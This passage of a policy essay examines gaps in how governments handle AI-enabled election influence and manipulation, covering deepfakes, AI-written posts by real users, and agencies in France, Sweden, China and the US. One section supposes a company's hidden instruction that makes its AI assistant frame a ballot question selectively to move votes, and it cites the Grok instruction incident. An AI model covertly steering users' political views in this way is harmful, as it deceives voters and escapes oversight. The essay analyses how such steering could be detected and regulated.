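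The government could also have told voters who was responsible. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, said publicly that Russia was targeting congressional candidates. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes a wider Russian campaign that used fake celebrities against Democrats. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that Warner and Himes said they had better access to intelligence under the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton.

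But voters were hearing about the attack from members of the targeted party, which gave many Republicans a reason to discount it. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a strongly anti-Trump newsletter, found no statement from the intelligence director, the FBI or CISA naming Russia by the night before the election. The newsletter could have missed one, so this is only weak evidence that there was none.

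It was unclear whether anyone had the power to make the AI companies correct their answers. The FTC's draft on steering does not target unintentional errors. Talarico could have sued for defamation, but as a candidate he would have had to prove that the company knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, and neither replied to NewsGuard's questions about the video.

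Talarico had also been the subject of an American deepfake. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an advertisement in which, CNN's Dale reported, a realistic fake Talarico spoke to the camera for more than a minute. Nobody had to trace the advertisement, because the committee published it itself. It appeared months before the Texas law's 30-day period and had no foreign sponsor to interest an intelligence agency.

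### Real people with AI-written posts

Suppose the retired teacher belongs to a group that opposes a tax bill. The group's app sends her a post that is written in her style and mentions the failure of her bank. She agrees with it and publishes it under her own name with two taps. Thousands of other members do the same, each with a differently worded post.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which organisers use AI to watch social media for stories that are gaining or losing popularity, and then choose a message. A language model rewrites the message for each member, using the member's background and earlier posts. The organisers see which versions do well and adjust the next round. Some systems can draft the instructions themselves, and some encourage members to supply information about their friends and neighbours.

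Parts of this already exist. The Israeli app Act.IL coordinated volunteers' posts until 2022, and Greenfly advertises that customers can "synchronize an army of advocates". LogiVote, which writes a different comment for each user to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. But Kunst and colleagues rely partly on companies' promotional material, which they treat as evidence of what the products are meant to do, and they do not measure how many people such campaigns persuade.

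Most rules on fake accounts don't apply, because the teacher's account is real. Kunst and colleagues cite research showing that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has narrowed its policy on coordinated deception to concentrate on hostile "threat actors". State laws that require bots to identify themselves don't cover a person who posts for herself. The EU's AI Act requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, and whether two taps count as a review is an open question.

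Election law doesn't restrict her either, because FEC rules exempt most unpaid online political activity by individuals. If the app paid her to praise gold coins, the FTC could require her to disclose the payment, but it has no such power over a post about a tax bill. Intelligence agencies would take an interest only if a foreign government were behind the app.

It isn't obvious that anyone should stop her. Kunst and colleagues consider whether these tools work rather like a trade union, by letting ordinary people act together against opponents with more money. Campaign groups have always given supporters letters to sign, but a legislator who received 5,000 identical letters could see that somebody had organised them. If the tools make every letter different, the legislator may wrongly conclude that 5,000 people wrote independently, even if all of them are sincere.

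Kunst and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate the organisers. They would treat the companies that coordinate the posts as political action committees, which have to disclose their funding. They would also give researchers access to platforms' data. Regulating the organisers would avoid judging what the teacher wrote. But it is hard to decide which organisers to include, since a parish group that shares suggested posts in a group chat does much the same thing on a small scale.

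### A tilted answer on a ballot question

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a popular AI assistant in a state that is about to vote on a tax on data centres. The tax would cost the company millions of dollars a year. An executive adds an instruction that users can't see. When users ask about the tax, the assistant must start with the jobs that might be lost, and mention the money the tax would raise for schools only if they ask about it. Everything the assistant tells users is true.

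Suppose 400,000 voters ask about the tax and the instruction moves 2% of them from supporting it to opposing it. Those 8,000 people change the margin by 16,000 votes.

Every American agency would struggle to find legal grounds to act. The company has not broken into anything, created a fake account or worked for a foreign government. The FEC's rules mainly concern elections for federal office, and this is a state ballot question. State agencies require companies to report what they spend on ballot measures, but the instruction took a minute to write, and the company could argue that it spent nothing. A law against the instruction would face a First Amendment objection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that companies may campaign on ballot questions.

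The FTC has the best chance, through the theory in its 2026 draft, but only if the company advertised its assistant as objective.

European authorities would have more legal options. They could try to apply the rules on political advertising, if those cover a private chat, and, from December 2027, the AI Act's duties for systems intended to influence votes. The company would probably argue that those duties don't apply because it intended the system only to answer questions.

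An authority would first have to find out about the instruction. This assistant would pass the accuracy tests that researchers ran before the 2026 midterms. A better test would be to ask it for arguments for and against many ballot measures and look for one where its answers were unusually lopsided. Even then, the company could say the bias was an accident of training unless someone obtained the instruction.

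A real incident suggests that a clumsy instruction is easier to catch than a subtle one. In May 2025, users noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. An assistant that mentioned jobs before schools, and only when asked about the tax, would attract much less attention.

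### Six kinds of gap

These cases show six ways a harm can fall outside the authorities' jurisdiction. It is easiest to tell whether lawmakers intended a gap when they wrote an exemption or voted on the question. In other cases, they passed the law before the technology existed.

**Some cases meet no trigger.** This gap is often deliberate. The FEC chose to exempt unpaid volunteers, and Congress chose to keep the military away from American audiences. No rule requires a political chatbot to name its sponsor during a conversation, which looks more like an oversight in rules written for older media. Texas's 30-day limit is harder to classify. Legislators chose it deliberately, but few can have been thinking of a fake candidate who talks convincingly for a minute.

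**The responsible agency lacks staff or powers.** Congress required four votes for the FEC to act so that neither party could use it against the other, but the commission cannot protect anyone when it has too few members to vote. The FCC's inability to collect its own fines is easier to defend because it guarantees the accused a jury trial, though it leaves the Justice Department to decide whether to pursue the fine.

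**Agencies wait for one another.** This is the hardest gap to prove, since an outsider cannot tell whether a silent agency is waiting, disagrees with the others or is protecting a source. In Kramer's case, the FCC clearly depends on the Justice Department. A week before the Talarico case, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies was weakening. The administration meant to stop officials from policing Americans' speech, but it probably did not intend to leave a private company and two Democrats to tell the public about a Russian fake.

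The FCC counted calls, and researchers counted views of the Talarico video, but neither figure shows how many voters changed their plans. Counting calls can be sensible, because the FCC could not have fined Kramer so quickly if it had needed to prove how many people stayed at home. No agency had the job of measuring the effect on turnout, but a researcher with the list of numbers could have tried. American voting records show who voted, though not how they voted, so the researcher could have compared the people Kramer called with similar people he didn't.

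**The company holds the evidence.** Some of this secrecy protects users, since few people would want a regulator to read what the teacher told a chatbot about her savings. But an inspector could read a hidden instruction about a ballot measure without seeing anyone's conversations. American officials often have to rely on companies' goodwill even for basic figures. The Regulatory Review notes that in October 2025 members of Congress wrote to social-media companies to ask how common bots were on their services.

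**Action comes too late.** Kramer made and sent his message within 36 hours, according to the League of Women Voters. The FCC fined him eight months later, and the civil judgment came 22 months after the message. Most of that delay is intentional, since people accused of breaking the law need time to respond. But warnings don't require a trial. A fact-check of the Talarico video was available within about a day. Even before then, the AI companies could have told users that the accusation was new and had little support, roughly as Brandt recommends. No American agency is responsible for alerting them, whereas Britain's Electoral Commission plans to alert candidates.

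An unintended gap in the rules can also become policy if officials know about it and choose to leave it. A Regulatory Review essay reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, which the essay takes to include laws requiring bots to identify themselves. In March, the White House recommended leaving AI regulation to existing agencies rather than creating a new federal body.

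## Whether moving the problem to another institution helps

The White House advises relying on existing agencies to deal with such gaps. Other proposals would create a single responsible body, make agencies coordinate, or ban manipulation in every setting. All of them assume that reorganising institutions changes what happens to people like the retired teacher. Reorganisation will achieve little if officials do what their political leaders want regardless of how a risk is labelled.

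### Does the category decide the outcome?

Four cases help test this. In two of them, the category changed but the technology did not, and in the other two, new people took charge under the same law.

| What changed | What stayed the same | What followed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 | Its models' ability to persuade | No persuasion score could block a release under its framework | OpenAI may have changed the category because it no longer wanted the restriction |
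| China gave human-like chatbots their own category in July 2026 | The chatbots and the lead regulator | Companion services need special safety assessments, while work assistants don't | Officials created the category because companions already worried them |
| New leaders took over CISA in 2025 | Its statute, and elections' status as critical infrastructure | CISA stopped much of its election work | The leaders also read the statute more narrowly |
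| The FTC reopened the Rytr case in 2025 | Section 5 of the FTC Act | It dropped its order against the toolmaker | The original complaint may have been legally weak |

In the OpenAI and Chinese cases, an institution's duties changed along with the category, but this doesn't show that the category caused the change, since the people who chose it knew what result they wanted. The CISA and FTC cases show that a category can't protect work that new leaders oppose. The law still matters, because leaders can leave a power unused more easily than they can acquire one.

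A better test would hold the officials and the threat constant and vary only the legal category. France came close to this in 2026. Its electoral code lets a judge order emergency measures against false claims that spread online on a massive scale before a vote. Nicolas Roche, head of the SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, told deputies that the procedure covers only national elections (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2026). His staff were willing to act against foreign operations during the municipal elections that March, but they couldn't use the procedure. He wants parliament to extend it.

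But the French case doesn't show that the missing power would have helped any voter. Few people saw the posts, and the platforms closed the accounts quickly anyway. In 2019 a Paris court had rejected an early attempt to use the procedure in a European election.

Judging from these cases, a category probably limits what an institution may do, and the institution's leaders decide how much of that to attempt. Moving the problem can help if the new institution has a power that the old one lacked and leaders who will use it. Moving it would probably have done little for American election offices in 2025, because the same administration controlled most of the federal agencies that might have taken over CISA's work.

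### Viginum, the French specialist

France created Viginum in 2021 to detect "foreign digital interference". It belongs to the SGDSN, which coordinates the government's work under SGDSN's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l’information*. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, set out its four legal criteria in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026):

- A foreign actor, state or private, must be directly or indirectly involved.
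- The content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- Someone must be spreading it deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means.
- The operation must aim to harm the nation's fundamental interests.

Viginum had 56 staff at the end of 2024, and Dhiver reported 65 full-time posts in May 2026. Viginum's staff trace the accounts, websites and companies behind an operation, but generally don't judge whether claims are true. An official told the Assemblée nationale that when information manipulation became a concern, France deliberately kept its cybersecurity agency focused on cybersecurity and gave the new work to a sister agency.

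The municipal elections were a fair test of how quickly Viginum could work. A network of government departments and independent regulators met weekly, warned candidates who had been targeted and published a bulletin every Friday. Viginum found four operations, two of them by known pro-Russian groups, according to Dhiver's interview with IRIS (2026), a French foreign-policy institute. Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said his staff can link an operation to a known group in six hours but may need two and a half months if the group is new. That difference is a good argument for a permanent staff who remember the groups they have already identified.

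It is less clear that exposure deters anyone. In May 2025 Viginum attributed 77 operations to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the Talarico video, and by April 2026 the total had passed 160, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Brillant also said that no tool reliably measures whether a campaign changed behaviour. He cited an Azerbaijani campaign about New Caledonia that got only a few dozen views on its posts but probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders.

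Viginum is designed to restrict free expression fairly little. It uses only publicly accessible material, cannot remove posts and does not investigate French actors. France's data-protection authority and an ethics committee supervise it. But a 2026 decree lets it collect data from small platforms as well as those with more than five million monthly visitors, and keep the data for longer. Foreign operators sometimes start on small sites, but a great many private citizens use them too, so the ethics committee will have more to check.

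Viginum has faced political suspicion despite its narrow mandate. One of the four operations targeted candidates of the left-wing party LFI. One of those candidates, François Piquemal, asked in the Assemblée nationale whether the government wanted to add a state secret to the foreign interference. Dhiver later said that a private company based in Israel was involved, but that open sources did not reveal who, if anyone, had hired it. Roche, a government appointee, chairs the election network and has himself asked whether it should be more independent for the 2027 presidential election.

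Viginum could do little to help the teacher. It could not read her private conversations, and it would have no jurisdiction over a French campaign or coin dealer. Openly hostile foreign propaganda also falls outside its remit. Roche mentioned pro-Trump accounts with tens of millions of followers, which have no reason to hide, and left such cases largely to the foreign ministry. Viginum therefore gives France a single responsible agency for only one kind of covert operation.

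### Sweden's broader public mission

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency does more to prepare the public. According to its *Our mission*, it identifies and helps counter misleading information that "antagonistic foreign powers" direct at Sweden, and it supports municipalities, companies and government bodies. The idea dates from the early 1950s. A witness told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Sweden had scrapped the earlier agency when peace seemed permanent. The present one opened in January 2022 with about 45 staff.

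One of the agency's first cases was a campaign claiming that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency publicly rejected the claim and warned that foreign accounts were spreading it. But some of the anger came from parents in Sweden who had lost custody of their children and were entitled to complain. An agency limited to foreign powers could answer the false story abroad without investigating those parents, though the story and their complaints were hard to separate online. Nobody has shown how many people the agency's warnings persuaded.

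The Swedish agency's clearest achievement may be public recognition. Laetitia Saint-Paul, a French deputy who has studied foreign interference, said that Swedes know their agency far better than the French know Viginum. A warning is more useful if people recognise the body that issues it. The government appoints an advisory board to ensure transparency, but the agency's director general chairs it, so it is a weak check on the agency's judgement. Limiting the agency's remit to foreign powers does more to protect Swedes' speech, but it also excludes advertisers, domestic campaigns and most fraudsters.

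Nordic Defence Sector's *Government presents Sweden's first national strategy for psychological defence* reports that Sweden's government, too, split the work, giving tasks under the strategy to several agencies.

### China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has much stronger powers and defines harm much more broadly. On 10 April 2026, it and four other government bodies issued rules, which took effect on 15 July, for chatbots that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a ban on using emotional manipulation to induce users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. The ban is not limited to financial decisions.

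Providers must assess the safety of a service before launching it, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. After two hours, they must remind users who show signs of dependence to take a break. If they detect a threat of suicide or a major loss of property, they must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The duty to intervene could help the teacher before she sent her savings to a fraudster, if a legitimate company ran the chatbot and noticed what was happening.

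The CAC also seems to have listened to objections. The draft would have required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). It would also have required companies to get separate consent to train models on any user's conversations. The final rules still include a duty to intervene but don't specify a human takeover, and they require separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

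Staff numbers would be a poor measure of the regime's capacity, because provincial offices review the assessments and companies must employ content moderators in proportion to their services. The rules are also too new to judge by results. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but officials can close a service.

These rules appear to have similar gaps. They exempt work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't provide continuing emotional interaction, so the coin dealer's savings adviser might be exempt. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, argue that the definitions are unclear and the standard for deciding who is vulnerable is too simple. They want regulators to consider a person's mental state. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they wouldn't restrain a Chinese operator whose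 chatbot talked only to Americans.

The rules severely restrict free expression. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that harms national "honor", violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's version. A chatbot could break these rules by telling the teacher something true. A government could adopt the safety assessments without the political censorship, but it would need courts or an independent body to stop the regulator from bringing the censorship back.

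### The American board that lasted four months

The Disinformation Governance Board is often cited as proof that Americans won't accept a single institution in charge of the problem. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told Congress about the board in April 2022. Opponents called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda department in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and attacked past political comments by its director, Nina Jankowicz. The department paused the board after three weeks, and Jankowicz resigned. In August Mayorkas abolished it on the advice of a panel led by former officials from a Republican and a Democratic administration.

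The case is a seriously flawed test of single ownership because the board had no power to investigate anyone or order a post removed. The department intended it to coordinate work its own agencies were already doing and to set safeguards for that work. Its name suggested otherwise, and its charter became public only in June, when two Republican senators released it. By then few critics were likely to accept the department's assurances.

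The panel saw no need for a separate board but thought the department should continue its work on disinformation. The same month, the department's inspector general reported that the department lacked a unified strategy for that work. So the problem the board was supposed to solve remained after the board failed politically.

France's Viginum had a better start because the government published the decree defining its powers and limited it to foreign operations. Even the far-right National Rally, which opposes EU action in this field, has praised it. The comparison supports publishing a mandate before starting work, but it can't show that the same precautions would have saved the American board. France doesn't have the First Amendment, and no government hostile to Viginum's work has yet taken charge of it. When a single office is responsible for the problem, such a government could end most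 of the work by closing that office.

### Coordination without a single owner

Coordination is meant to connect agencies without giving any of them control of the whole problem. Brillant suggested a European "centre of excellence" in February 2025, according to Agence Europe's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European ‘centre of excellence’*. The EU has since created a European Centre for Democratic Resilience as part of its European Democracy Shield, a programme against information manipulation.

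The centre is meant to help governments share analyses, tools and methods, and France leads a working group on common standards. But Dhiver said France had firmly opposed a "European Viginum", and that the centre must not monitor national debates or collect data about them. These limits protect member states from a distant body that might judge their politics, but they also mean the centre can do little for a country with no capable agency of its own. Even with them, National Rally deputies regard the wider programme as an intrusion by the Commission.

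Britain's Defending Democracy Taskforce, created in November 2022, brings together ministers, officials, police and intelligence agencies under the security minister. It can ask them to treat foreign interference, threats against politicians and election security as parts of one problem. It has no power of its own to fine a company or order it to change a chatbot, and it works mostly in private, so outsiders can't easily tell which results are due to it. If the teacher lived in Britain, the taskforce could decide who should take her case, but it could not create a law to cover a domestic campaign that used true statements.

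### One rule for every setting

A legislature could supply that missing law by passing a general ban on manipulation. The ban would forbid anyone to run an AI system that conceals its purpose and exploits what it has learned about a person's vulnerabilities to change her decisions. It would apply to all four of the teacher's chatbots. The coin dealer couldn't escape it by arguing for a tax change instead of selling coins, and investigators wouldn't have to find a foreign sponsor.

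The AI Act's ban comes closest, but it requires actual or likely significant harm, which is hard to show for a changed vote. Without that condition, the ban would cover more manipulation but also more ordinary persuasion. For example, the health chatbot frightens a smoker with true descriptions of emphysema. If it also remembers that the smoker's father died of the disease and mentions him, it is exploiting a vulnerability, perhaps to the smoker's great benefit. A rule could permit this when the chatbot openly says it is trying to help people quit, but the same rule would permit an equally open political campaign to use a voter's grief.

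A legislature would still have to choose an enforcer, and that choice can bring back the old boundaries, as in France's plan for enforcing the AI Act's bans. In the United States, a general ban would face strict scrutiny whenever it covered political speech.

*Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026), a background paper for a group of governments, concludes that no single measure will be enough. It favours a limited role for criminal law, aimed at uses such as fraud, impersonation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. A duty to disclose a chatbot's sponsor and purpose could accompany those offences, and officials can enforce such a duty without judging the chatbot's arguments.

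### Relying on the agencies that exist

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators with expertise in their own fields and on industry-led standards, rather than create a federal rulemaking body for AI. The framework, published on 20 March, is not binding and does not direct any agency to act (Holland & Knight, 2026).

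Critics usually underestimate the case for this approach. The FTC already knows how to investigate dishonest sellers, and prosecutors know how to trace stolen money. A new agency would need years to hire staff and defend its powers in court. Dividing authority also makes it harder for one group of officials to control political speech, which people have reason to fear after the fights over CISA and the Disinformation Governance Board.

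How much the framework would help the teacher depends on who rented the chatbot. It addresses the fraudster by recommending that Congress strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target older people. It would let states keep enforcing general consumer-protection laws, which could apply to the coin dealer. It calls for national security agencies to understand the capabilities of the most advanced models, which might help against the foreign state. It has no specific proposal for the domestic campaign and doesn't mention elections or influence operations.

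Some of its other proposals could weaken the agencies it relies on. One would bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models, which would protect companies in Rytr's position. Another would let Americans seek redress when a federal agency tried to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". This is a useful protection against political pressure, but if Congress worded it broadly, an official might hesitate to tell an AI company that its chatbot was repeating a Russian fake.

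The Regulatory Review objects that lawmakers did not design the existing agencies' mandates for influence operations. This is correct, but the FCC dealt with the fake Biden calls under a law about caller identification. Old mandates can work when the conduct happens to involve something they already cover. The framework gives no reason to expect this of a private political conversation.

### The argument for overlap

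The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, that giving several agencies partly overlapping powers can make government more reliable, even though it can look wasteful. Engineers give a machine a backup because any part may fail. Similarly, a second agency can catch what the first missed, as long as the two don't fail for the same reason.

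Suppose each of three agencies has a 50% chance of acting on a harmful operation and a 5% chance of wrongly acting against a lawful speaker. If their decisions are independent, the probabilities are:

| Arrangement | Chance of acting on a harmful operation | Chance of wrongly acting against a lawful speaker |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 50% | 5% |
| Any of the three may act | 87.5% | 14.3% |
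| All three must agree | 12.5% | 0.0125% |

When institutions' responsibilities overlap, they catch more manipulation but also make more mistakes about lawful speech. The extra mistakes are acceptable when the response is mild, such as telling an AI company about a suspicious customer, because the company can check the information. They are much harder to accept when the response is a fine or a ban, where a second opinion from a court is worth the delay.

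In practice, agencies are rarely independent of one another. The American offices that tracked foreign influence did overlapping work in 2024, but all of them answered to the president, and the administration closed or reduced three of them within seven months. European investigators depend on X for much of their evidence, which is another shared weakness. State attorneys general, foreign governments and private researchers are better backups because one election result or one company's decision is less likely to stop them all.

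Overlap can also let each agency assume that another will act. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi address this in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), a study of American agencies whose responsibilities overlap or depend on one another. They argue that Congress often has good reasons to divide authority and that merging agencies may only move the conflict inside a larger organisation. They recommend tools such as mandatory consultation, written agreements, joint rules and White House supervision.

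A written agreement between the FTC, the FEC and CISA could specify which agency contacts an AI company first and how soon the others must reply. It would be cheap and wouldn't need a new agency. Such agreements are usually unenforceable in court, though, so they depend on leaders who want them to work. White House supervision can settle disputes faster, but it makes the agencies more likely to change direction together.

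### Records that would help under any arrangement

Whichever institution is responsible, agencies need to know whether they are counting the same things. France's Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan (2026) reports in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* that Viginum has documented 259 manipulative "phenomena" since 2021, 174 of them linked to foreign interference. In the same month, Brillant told deputies that Viginum had detected about 300 foreign operations in 2024 alone. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions, but a legislator deciding on Viginum's budget could draw opposite conclusions from them.

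A common incident report could be short. For a chatbot, it should include:

- One reference number for the whole operation, with any connected accounts or websites listed under it.
- The operator and sponsor, if known, and how confident the investigators are.
- The model and any hidden instructions about what users should believe or do.
- The number of users and conversations, recorded separately from any evidence that people changed their minds.
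- The dates on which the operation began, someone detected it, agencies learned of it and someone acted.
- Every agency that declined to act, with its legal or practical reason.

The company running the chatbot could supply most of the technical information, though its reports would need occasional checks. Outside researchers could do some of this checking if they had access. In its *Rapport sur la campagne des élections municipales 2026*, Arcom asks for the EU's existing transparency tools, including public advertising libraries and data access for researchers, to work in practice.

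The record of refusals would be the easiest to produce, but agencies have the least incentive to publish it. If the FTC turned away the teacher's case because there was no sale, the FEC because there was no candidate, and CISA because it had no staff, a new agency would address only part of the problem. Fixing the first two refusals would require a change in the law, and fixing the third would require a larger budget.
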